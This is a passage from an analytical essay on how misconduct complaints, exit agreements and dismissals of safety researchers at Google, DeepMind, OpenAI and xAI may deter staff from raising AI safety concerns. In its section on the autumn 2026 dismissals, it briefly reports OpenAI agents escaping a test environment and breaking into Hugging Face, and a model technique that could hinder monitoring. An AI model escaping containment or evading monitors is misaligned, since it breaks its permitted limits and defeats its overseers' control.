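These events could have reduced criticism of Google's AI even if nobody became more afraid. The team had lost both its leaders, other members were looking for jobs elsewhere, and Google had given its lawyers a formal role in sensitive research. Google promised to double its AI ethics staff, but Tech Brew (2022) found that some former members saw little progress a year later.

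### The complaint at DeepMind

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, took nine months to dismiss a senior researcher after a colleague formally accused him of sexual assault. The Financial Times reported the case in 2022, giving the accuser the pseudonym Julia. She also published an anonymous open letter. The timeline below is based on both sides' accounts in Fortune.

| Date | Event |
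|---|---|
| September 2019 | DeepMind tells the researcher to have no further contact with Julia, according to the company |
| December 2019 | Julia files an internal complaint |
| May 2020 | The first investigation ends, and she appeals |
| July 2020 | DeepMind resolves the complaint |
| September 2020 | DeepMind dismisses the researcher without severance pay |

Julia said that DeepMind placed no restrictions on the researcher until his dismissal and that he kept contacting her during the investigation. DeepMind says there were restrictions. Both accounts could be partly right if he ignored an instruction. But if the company's date is correct, DeepMind knew of some problem three months before her formal complaint.

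By Julia's account, DeepMind told her to stay out of the building where the man she had reported worked, for her own safety, and to tell nobody about the complaint. Her manager, who did not know about it, repeatedly pressed her to attend meetings in that building, and she could not explain why she was staying away. DeepMind could have told the manager that she had permission to stay away without telling him why.

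Julia also accused the company of investigating slowly on purpose. British employees generally have three months, less a day, from the last incident to bring a claim to an employment tribunal, and DeepMind's first investigation took about five months. The company said it was wrong to suggest that it prolonged investigations so that the deadline would pass. Even an unintentionally slow investigation can cause someone to lose her legal remedy, so an employer could avoid suspicion by telling complainants about the deadline at the start.

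Two former employees told the Financial Times that DeepMind put its brand and its top researchers' reputations ahead of the safety of possible victims. Matt Whaley, a trade union officer, said he had advised five employees on sexual harassment complaints since 2018. They had the impression that the accused person's technical skills had counted for more than their own safety. But DeepMind did sometimes act against powerful people. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, left in 2019 after an independent investigation into claims that he bullied staff. He later apologized publicly.

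DeepMind said it takes all such allegations extremely seriously and had investigated Julia's thoroughly. After May 2020, it improved its guidance on raising concerns, its training for investigators and managers, and its support for people during an investigation. Julia had asked for more, including a two-month limit on investigations, regular outside audits and an end to non-disclosure agreements for victims of harassment. She spent nine months trying to get the company to agree, then went public.

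These accounts describe a badly delayed misconduct case. They do not mention a dispute about an AI system or indicate that the people who handled Julia's complaint also made decisions about safety. It is unclear whether DeepMind's researchers drew any lessons from the case about raising safety concerns, and the non-disclosure agreements make this harder to find out. Whaley told Fortune that Julia's case was not the worst he had dealt with at DeepMind, but that such agreements stopped him from saying more.

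### Complaints about OpenAI's chief executive

An employee can escalate a complaint about a chief executive only to the board. OpenAI's board was also supposed to protect the company's mission if commercial pressure made the company less safe. The same few directors therefore received both complaints about Sam Altman, the chief executive, and concerns about how he handled safety.

In autumn 2023, a small number of senior leaders told OpenAI's board that CEO Sam Altman had been psychologically abusive and had pitted employees against each other, according to a Washington Post report based on two unnamed people familiar with the board's thinking. Several employees said they feared retaliation. One told the board that Altman had become hostile after receiving critical feedback and had undermined that employee within their own team. Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were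 Warned of Abusive Behavior* reprints parts of the Post's report. The board fired Altman on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and OpenAI reinstated him within five days.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said in remarks quoted by Quartz that people were very scared to go against him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. This is the closest thing at OpenAI to evidence of a link between conduct and silence on safety, since someone who fears the chief executive's reaction to any criticism has reason to withhold concerns about both misconduct and safety. But it fits the common-cause explanation better than carry-over. If Toner is right, staff feared Altman himself and would have done so even if they had never heard of a mishandled misconduct claim. Toner was also a party to the dispute, and lost her board seat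 when Altman returned.

Several of the people involved testified in 2026 in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a former director, said he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board had heard about a "toxic culture" in which others copied the dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

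Altman rejected this picture of him under oath. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him describing himself in those words. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the outcome does not settle whether Altman mistreated or misled his staff.

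### A lie that was also a safety matter

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no.

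If Murati is right, this concerned both conduct and safety, like the hypothetical case of the executive who misled the board. But she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". An organization that sorted complaints by the labels people gave them might never have sent hers to its safety staff.

Murati's distrust made the company safer in this instance because it led her to check what she had heard. But she was one of OpenAI's most senior executives and could ask the general counsel. A junior tester who heard the same thing from a manager might have had no way to check it, and could have raised the matter only by accusing a superior of lying.

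Murati gave the board damaging evidence about Altman but did not want the board to fire him. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she pressed the directors to justify the decision more fully and feared that the company would fall apart.

More than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return, but some may have signed even though they shared the executives' complaints. Some people who identified themselves as employees described intense pressure from colleagues to sign. Staff also expected to make a lot of money by selling shares in the company a few months later. Sutskever signed too, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

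A simple calculation shows how little such a figure reveals. Suppose a fifth of employees privately agreed with the complaints, and 80 percent of them signed anyway, along with 99 percent of everyone else. The share who signed would be:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 95%

The letter is therefore compatible with substantial private criticism, although it does not show that there was any.

### The law firm's review

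In December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events surrounding Sam Altman's dismissal as chief executive. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

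The summary does not address whether the executives' complaints were true or whether anyone had faced retaliation. Staff who had gone to the board in fear learned only that the new directors had full confidence in Altman, who rejoined the board at the same time. A full report might have identified these staff, but OpenAI could have said how many complaints the firm examined and whether it found evidence of retaliation.

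*OpenAI #16*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes at length from reporting by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker, who found that many current and former employees were shocked at how little the company disclosed. Altman told the reporters he believed that every director who joined after his return had heard the findings in an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge flatly denied this. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, has defended the review as thorough and independent.

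WilmerHale's conclusion about safety is narrow. Even if the directors objected to no particular product, they could have fired Altman over his honesty because they relied on him for information about safety. A board that cannot rely on its chief executive has a safety problem even if it considers every current product safe. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for Musk, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it.

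The old board also treated Altman badly. WilmerHale found that it had rushed its decision, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer its concerns. A slower process might have produced findings that employees and investors could judge for themselves. Instead, the staff who had complained saw the board act on their concerns and then lose, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Those staff could reasonably have concluded that even a sympathetic board could not protect them, but nobody has surveyed them.

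OpenAI's safety staff kept objecting after Altman's return. In February 2024, Altman told a meeting that safety teams had been "looped in" on a plan for a vast chip company. Jan Leike, who led a team working on controlling highly capable AI, wrote to Altman, urging him not to falsely suggest that the teams had approved it. Leike had earlier complained to Murati that his team was not getting the computing power the company had promised, and she told him to stop pressing the point.

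By the end of 2024, OpenAI had closed Leike's team and another that studied the risks of advanced AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the second team, testified that the company offered its members other jobs, but that she left because she saw none that would let her continue the same work. With those teams gone, a drop in safety warnings would be weak evidence that the outcome of the executives' complaints had scared anyone into silence.

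### Exit agreements

OpenAI also used contracts to discourage former employees from criticizing it on any subject. Until May 2024, people who left had to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to a post on the forum LessWrong that AIWI cites, the agreements had bound more than 500 people for life. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign, which put about $2 million, or 85 percent of his family's net worth, at risk.

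After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the promise was mutual. According to the LessWrong post, only five people have publicly confirmed their release, but others may have been released without announcing it.

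The threat could deter people from speaking up even if OpenAI never carried it out. The engineer in the earlier example would lose 30 through retaliation and has a 50 percent chance of being heard. If she puts the risk of retaliation at 24 percent, she raises any concern worth more than 14.4 to her (0.24 × 30 / 0.5). If she believes that a contract makes the loss certain, she raises only concerns worth more than 60 (1 × 30 / 0.5).

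An exit agreement can silence a former employee about both harassment and a dangerous model. Her silence about the model then comes from the agreement, not from what she learned from a colleague's complaint, though it might look like an effect of the complaint. Since 2022, California's Silenced No More Act has prevented employers from using exit agreements to stop people from describing unlawful acts at work, such as harassment. No similar rule covered an AI danger that broke no law. A former OpenAI employee could therefore have had a clearer right to describe a harassing manager than a neglected safety test.

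A second dispute arose in July 2024, when insiders said that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied ever barring such reports. Transformer notes that the company published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and 12 others published the Right to Warn letter weeks after OpenAI withdrew the exit terms. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to allow open criticism from staff as long as it didn't reveal trade secrets, and not to retaliate against anyone who went public after other routes had failed.

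The letter's signatories who feared retaliation cited the industry's history of it. They had evidently drawn conclusions from what happened to other people, as the argument's second premise predicts. However, they meant people who had raised concerns about AI or similar risks, and did not mention harassment complaints. The letter is good evidence that the treatment of one safety critic can frighten another, but it provides no evidence that the handling of misconduct claims has the same effect.

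Six of the 13 signed anonymously. Of the seven who gave their names, AIWI lists only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as a current employee. The others had already left OpenAI or DeepMind. Former employees can speak more freely because their old managers can no longer demote or dismiss them, which is why a threat to their equity was so important. Nanda's signature shows that at least one DeepMind researcher was willing to criticize industry practice under his own name two years after Julia's letter, but it is weak evidence of whether his colleagues were willing too.

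### What 22 cases can show

AIWI includes Kokotajlo and Gebru in a 2026 collection of people who raised concerns about AI and technology companies. It reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, naming the people in six and keeping 16 anonymous. The other four named people worked at Facebook, Google, Tesla and Microsoft. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000 but is still unemployed.

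AIWI found that every named case led to some change at the company. This does not show that people who speak up are likely to succeed, because cases that changed nothing attract fewer news reports and inquiries and so are less likely to appear in a collection based on public sources. Like the other whistleblower samples, the collection also leaves out people who never spoke up. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side.

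Journalists made all 16 anonymous cases public within about a year. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. That may be right, but the named cases cover most of a decade, and a journalist's source may later decide to come forward. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI, Musk's AI company, for five. Those numbers could reflect worse problems, more employees willing to talk, or more reporters covering the two companies.

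Another weakness of the collection for testing carry-over is that its summaries can omit misconduct claims. AIWI chose cases because they involved concerns about AI, and it describes Gebru's as a dispute over ethics research without mentioning the harassment complaints that Bloomberg reported. Other people in the collection might also have made or witnessed misconduct claims that the summaries leave out. AIWI could find out by asking the people it contacts.

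One of the anonymous cases suggests that employees may also stay silent because they fear being identified. In February 2026, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, documents and email. The team used it to compare news stories with internal communications and identify which employees could have leaked the information. An engineer who knows about this tool may decide not to contact a journalist about a dangerous model, even if OpenAI handles harassment complaints well.

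## When a dissenter is dismissed for misconduct

Organizations sometimes accuse their own critics of misconduct. If an organization dismisses an engineer for misconduct soon after she objects to a launch, she may say the charge is an excuse to get rid of her, and her colleagues have to decide whom to believe. They may become more reluctant to raise safety concerns even if the charge is true.

### True accusations and pretexts

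An employer can use misconduct that did happen as a pretext, which is a stated reason for a dismissal that hides the real one. For example, an engineer may have sent a confidential file to her personal email account, but her employer dismissed her for her criticism and ignored other people who sent themselves confidential files. Proof that she broke the rule therefore doesn't establish why she was dismissed.

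Rules that most people occasionally break are the easiest to misuse. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 10 of whom have criticized its safety decisions, and 60 percent of both groups broke a rule on handling documents in the past year. If the company searches only the critics' accounts, it catches and dismisses six people, each for a real violation. The other 54 people who broke the rule keep their jobs because nobody checked. The company could truthfully say that it dismisses everyone it catches. An outsider would have to ask how the company chose whom to investigate in order to detect the problem.

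Under at-will employment, an employer can usually dismiss someone on a pretext unless the law forbids the real reason. A critic who sues must therefore show that the law protected what she did. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI as saying that existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to the press or other private third parties.

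### How US courts test the employer's reason

Federal courts often use a three-step test called burden-shifting, which comes from the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in McDonnell Douglas v. Green. After McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, he joined an illegal protest that blocked roads to its plant. When he reapplied, the company cited the protest and refused to rehire him. The Court held that this was a legitimate reason, but that Green must have a chance to show it was a pretext for discrimination, for example with evidence that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done comparable things. Green lost when the case returned to the lower courts.

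Courts later adapted the test to retaliation:

1. The employee shows that she did something the law protects, that the employer penalized her, and that there is some sign of a link.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason, with some evidence, but does not have to prove that it was the real one.
3. The employee proves that the reason was a pretext. Under the main federal law on workplace discrimination, she must show that she would have kept her job if she had not complained.

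Some whistleblower laws use a "contributing factor" standard, which is easier for employees to meet. The employee has to show only that her report played some part in the decision to dismiss her. The employer must then show a high probability that it would have dismissed her anyway, a standard called "clear and convincing evidence." California's general whistleblower law and the federal law that protects people who report fraud at public companies both work this way.

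The choice of standard mattered in Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint, reported that his supervisor told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong shades so that PPG would not have to buy it back. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled for the company because Lawson had not shown that this reason was a pretext. In 2022 the California Supreme Court decided that the contributing-factor standard applies to such cases, so employees like Lawson do not have to prove pretext.

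Employers rarely write down an illegal reason for a dismissal, so much of the evidence is indirect. A dismissal looks suspicious if it comes a few days after a report, but not if it comes 20 months later, as the Supreme Court found in 2001. An employer may also go ahead with a plan it made before the complaint. Courts compare the employee with others who broke the same rule without complaining. They also look at whether the employer's explanation has changed, for example from a breach of trust to poor performance. Many courts ask only whether the employer honestly believed its reason, so in those courts a company that acts in good faith on a false accusation has not used a pretext.

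### One case under both standards

Suppose a tester warns her managers in writing that a planned launch would break the law. Three weeks later, the company discovers that she broke its rules by sending a confidential report to her personal email account to work on it at home. It dismisses her the following week. Two colleagues who did the same last year got written warnings, but their files were less sensitive. Her manager had also written to another manager that she had been "impossible since the launch memo".

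A jury that hears all this might see a 90 percent chance that her warning played some part in the decision, and a 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Under burden-shifting, she has to show that she would probably have kept her job if she had not given the warning. The jury puts that chance at 40 percent, so she loses. Under the contributing-factor standard, the 90 percent chance is more than enough for her part of the case. The company then has to show that it would, with high probability, have dismissed her anyway. Courts don't define this as a number, but if the jury takes it to mean at least 75 percent, the company's 60 percent is not enough and she wins.

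| Chance the company would have dismissed her anyway | Burden-shifting | Contributing factor |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | She wins | She wins |
| 60% | She loses | She wins |
| 85% | She loses | She loses |

Both standards produce some wrong results when the evidence is this mixed. In 100 cases with a 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed the person anyway, burden-shifting denies compensation to 40 people who lost their jobs because they spoke up. The contributing-factor standard compensates all 100, including the 60 whom the company would have dismissed anyway. Legislators who choose it accept those 60 payments, and one justification is that a withheld warning can harm people outside the company.

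### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* identifies them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling highly capable AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent some time on the safety team. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what OpenAI thought the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman five months earlier, so office politics may also have been a motive for dismissing him.

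Aschenbrenner told his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had written a memo criticizing OpenAI's defenses against foreign spies and shared it with board members, and that human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* points out that these details come from Aschenbrenner. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation".

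Aschenbrenner says that the document gave OpenAI a reason to discipline him, and that the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI says the memo played no part in its decision. No court or published review is known to have settled the dispute.

### Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president in charge of product policy, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which relays the Journal's report, OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male coworker. She called this "absolutely false". The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

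The public facts fit several explanations. Beiermeister may have discriminated against the man, and OpenAI might have dismissed anyone who did so. The accusation may be false, but OpenAI may have believed it after an honest inquiry, which would be unjust to her. Or executives may have used the complaint, true or false, to remove someone who was in their way. Only this last explanation involves a pretext. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter.

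Unlike most leak cases, this one involves a colleague who says Beiermeister wronged him, so OpenAI has a reason to keep the details private. But keeping them private also leaves her with a damaging public accusation and no public findings to challenge.

### Devin Kim

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report published in Claims Journal, summarizes his allegations. Kim says that he repeatedly pushed for safeguards on the chatbot Grok and that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected them. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to company leaders.

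Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those instructions. If so, the presentation might have revealed this to Ba's superiors, which would give Ba a motive for the timing of Kim's dismissal. The timing could also be a coincidence, if xAI had already decided to dismiss Kim for some other reason.

The lawsuit argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including discrimination. This wording probably matters legally, because California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but not those who warn only of danger.

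Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to Reuters, and the report gives no reason from either company for the dismissal. Kim's lawyers therefore can't yet use the report to test whether a stated reason was a pretext. If xAI accuses him in court of misconduct or poor work, they can compare that with whatever the company told him in 2025. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

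### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026

The most detailed dispute follows an incident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records for six days. Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at the company; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

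OpenAI said the researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers' work and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns.

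The researchers replied in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees, which they published on October 8, and in separate posts. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports their accounts:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.
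- **Wang** said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so.
- **Balesni** said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied sharing any intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual".

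Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and CNBC, adds that Wang said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. According to the letter, Balesni had support from executives and board members, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

The usual signs of pretext are inconclusive here. All three researchers posted in September about safety or in favor of slowing AI development, and they lost their jobs soon afterward. But on September 1, The Information had published a story about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor, so the company also had a reason to look for leaks. The researchers deny being the source.

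Their shared views may be only weak evidence that they were chosen for their opinions if most of their colleagues held the same views. If 60 percent of OpenAI's safety staff had posted similar things, the chance that three people chosen without regard to their opinions had all done so would be about 22 percent (0.6³). If only 20 percent had, the chance would be under 1 percent. Nobody has published the real figure, though more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a July letter about pacing AI development.

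OpenAI's public explanation has not changed much. From the start it referred to both accessing and handling information, which would cover Wang's case as well as the other two. The public explanation differs more from the private one Korbak reports. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to its communication with METR when it spoke to Forlini, but Korbak says that was the only reason he was given. Written reasons would show whether he misunderstood or OpenAI's public account was incomplete.

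OpenAI can cite its 2024 dismissals for alleged leaks as precedent, but critics can reply that those cases also involved safety researchers. Too little is known about how OpenAI treated product engineers who mishandled similar information to make a useful comparison with other employees.

As of October 11, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review that had tested either account. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but in November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four evaluators working inside the company.

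### The employer's case

Confidentiality rules have to apply to safety researchers too. Safety staff often need wide access to a company's models and records, so exempting them would seriously weaken its security. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in OpenAI's investigation concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, which could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. Even a well-meaning nonprofit may have weak security. If every researcher could decide which outsiders to trust, one careless employee could expose the company's secrets.

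Bullock, who had not formed a firm opinion on the dismissals, thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Strict enforcement might even help those groups, since a company will give evaluators more access if it trusts everyone involved to respect the agreed limits.

Dissenters can also commit misconduct. If raising a safety concern protected people from discipline, anyone who expected to be accused of misconduct would have a reason to raise a concern first. People who complain about a dissenter deserve the same protection as any other complainant. Suppose a man reports that a senior colleague denied him a promotion because of his sex, and the company drops the case because she is a prominent critic of its next launch. The company has then failed him to protect someone valuable, as organizations in other sectors have done for executives and stars. His colleagues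 could conclude that complaints against well-known safety advocates are useless.

An employer's failure to publish proof of misconduct is only weak evidence that it has none. Publishing the details could expose a complainant, lead to a defamation suit or, if the misconduct was a leak, spread the leaked information further. The dismissed employee can usually speak more freely, and may leave out the worst parts.

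### A fair hearing for the accused

These arguments all support punishing misconduct, but only if the employer has established that it happened. Most private employers in the United States have no general legal duty to provide due process, which here means a fair procedure before the penalty, but the rule for many government employees is a useful benchmark. In 1985, the Supreme Court ruled that public employees with a right to keep their jobs must hear the charges and the evidence, and have a chance to reply, before they are dismissed. The Cleveland school board had fired one of the employees in the case, a security guard named James Loudermill, for dishonesty because he had not disclosed a felony conviction. He said he had thought it was a misdemeanor, and the board could not have judged his honesty without hearing that.

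Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident. Logs could show that she opened it, but not whether she meant to. An investigator would need to hear her explanation and check it against her request to the IT department and her message to the executive. If Korbak's account is accurate, he had even less chance to respond, because nobody told him what he had allegedly said to METR or when. OpenAI says its investigation was thorough, and it may have checked these points without disclosing that it did.

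A company that suspects a leak may need to cut off someone's access immediately. It can still pay the person while it hears their response, so security rarely requires an immediate dismissal.

### How a justified dismissal can silence colleagues

Suppose a company dismisses a researcher for sending an evaluator files that she knew were off limits, and the accusation is true. Her colleagues saw her criticize a launch and then leave, but they never saw the files. As with other hidden outcomes, they can reasonably become more suspicious of a company that did nothing wrong. Because she criticized the launch publicly, her departure is also more noticeable than that of someone who had never said anything controversial.

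Even colleagues who fully trust the company may say less, because they do not know which rule she broke. A tester who normally sends an evaluator ten kinds of information might hear that the company dismissed someone for sharing the wrong kind, but not which kind it was. If the tester could lose her job over a mistake, she may stop sending all ten, including the nine that are useful and allowed. Wang, Korbak and Balesni describe something similar in their letter, saying that former colleagues have become afraid to work in ways that used to be normal. That is their impression, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested it.

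Explaining the rule would solve much of this second problem without revealing anything about the person. A company can tell staff that they may discuss test results with an approved evaluator but may not send model architecture. It can also name someone who will answer questions about unclear cases in writing. OpenAI said the three researchers had violated "clear policies" but, according to Bot Mutiny, did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which ones.

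Suspicion about motives is harder to remove, because staff need some reason to believe evidence they cannot see. An organization could disclose who decided on the dismissal, whether the dissenter had criticized that person, and whether the accused had a chance to reply. A large company could also publish how many people it investigated for mishandling information in the past two years, what prompted the investigations, and how many ended in dismissal. Staff could then detect selective searches like those in the example of the 100 researchers. The same figures would identify individuals in a nonprofit of ten people, so an outsider whom both sides accept would have to read the file and report only a conclusion.

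The organization can also give the dismissed person specific written reasons and permission to publish them, with other people's names and technical secrets removed. A person with a strong case would have good reason to publish. Someone who keeps the reasons private may just want to move on, but colleagues would still know that the company had been willing to make its explanation public. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to the three researchers in writing, and said he expects it will not.

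## Ways of handling complaints and the evidence that they work

Organizations can handle complaints in many ways, but researchers have tested only a few. The best experiment shows that a carefully designed survey gets more people to disclose harassment. Studies of formal complaint procedures are less encouraging, and the case for most other designs rests on plausible arguments and a few examples. No trial has measured whether a better complaints process leads staff to raise more concerns about AI systems.

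### Formal complaint procedures

Under a formal grievance procedure, an employee files a complaint and the employer promises to investigate it and punish any violation. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) examines whether these procedures reduce harassment, using the share of managers who were women as its measure. Harassment drives women out of their jobs, so a procedure that reduces it should raise that share. The number of complaints would be a poor measure because a good procedure may produce more of them.

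The researchers asked 805 private US employers when they had adopted various programs and matched the answers to annual government data on each workforce from 1971 to 2002. They compared each workplace before and after it adopted a procedure, accounting for its other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

On average, Asian-American women were the only group of women whose share of management jobs fell significantly after an employer introduced a grievance procedure. Where women held less than 6.7 percent of management jobs, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women all fell. Where women held more than 37.5 percent, the declines for Black and Asian-American women disappeared and the share of Hispanic women rose. Dobbin and Kalev think the results were better in workplaces with more women managers because women are more likely than men to believe a complaint.

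Training managers to notice harassment and step in worked better than training all employees in what the rules forbid. After manager training, the share of white women managers rose by about 16 percent where few managers were women, and the shares of the three minority groups rose by 14 to 16 percent where many managers were women. After training for all employees, the share of white women managers fell. Manager training did not, however, improve the results of grievance procedures.

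The study did not measure harassment or anyone's willingness to report it, and employers may have made other changes at the same time. In a separate brief for employers, Dobbin and Kalev state that half of discrimination and harassment complaints produce retaliation. They base this on complaints filed with the federal equal employment agency, about half of which include a charge of retaliation. These charges are allegations, and people who go to a federal agency have probably had worse experiences than most complainants.

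*The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination* also concludes that spending more on these procedures is unlikely to change outcomes much. Employers still need some way to investigate an assault. Dobbin and Kalev would keep formal procedures for the most serious cases and offer other options alongside them.

### A hospital's reforms

Johns Hopkins Medicine, a large American hospital system, discovered serious misconduct by a doctor and asked researchers from a British university to study why staff did not speak up. *Improving Employee Voice About Transgressive or Disruptive Behavior* (Dixon-Woods, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) describes confidential interviews with 20 senior leaders and 47 frontline staff in 2014. Interviewees described "untouchables", usually senior doctors who could mistreat people without consequences because they were powerful or brought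 in a lot of money. In one account, a nurse could not get a doctor to put on an isolation gown. Some staff had stopped raising concerns because doing so was risky and changed nothing.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that failing to deal with the untouchables eroded trust in senior management. This is closer to evidence of carry-over than most findings from other sectors, because the interviews covered both patient safety and bad behavior by colleagues. But the interviewees were volunteers, and the hospital's strict hierarchy could have kept them from speaking up about both.

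The hospital presented these unflattering findings at open meetings, trained its leaders to encourage people to speak, and expanded Safe at Hopkins, a program that works outside the normal chain of command. When someone reports a bully, the program's staff can interview many people about behavior in the department without naming anyone. This makes it harder for the bully to work out who complained.

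Over two years, the program handled 382 reports and carried out 55 in-depth reviews. Nine people eventually lost their positions of power. The decisions were confidential, but colleagues could see that a doctor's role had changed. Several staff members came forward after the open meetings, including one who wanted to test whether the leaders were serious.

Nobody has formally evaluated these reforms. The paper does not give the number of reports made before the program expanded, and its coauthors include three of the leaders who carried out the changes. Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe the reforms as hypotheses for others to test.

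### Independent investigators

An investigator who does not report to the accused, or to anyone who depends on the accused, has less reason to protect them, and staff may find the findings easier to believe. In a Future of Life Institute survey, all four companies that answered the question claimed this kind of independence, saying their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and bring in outside experts without approval. Only one also listed a budget for hiring outside AI experts without management's approval.

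A complaint process can be independent at one stage but not at the next. At OpenAI, a manager still has a say in the outcome. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the Compliance team's independence from lawyers, human resources and executives ambiguous. It also notes that OpenAI does not rule out invoking attorney-client privilege, which could keep discussions of a report out of a later retaliation case.

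An outside employment lawyer may be well suited to investigate harassment but unable to judge whether a test of a model was adequate. Someone who can judge that may work for a competitor or be a friend of the person who ran the test. Safety disputes therefore probably need a technical reviewer as well as an independent investigator. A company could learn how much independence matters by giving the same anonymized case files to internal and outside investigators and comparing their conclusions.

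### Feedback and checks for retaliation

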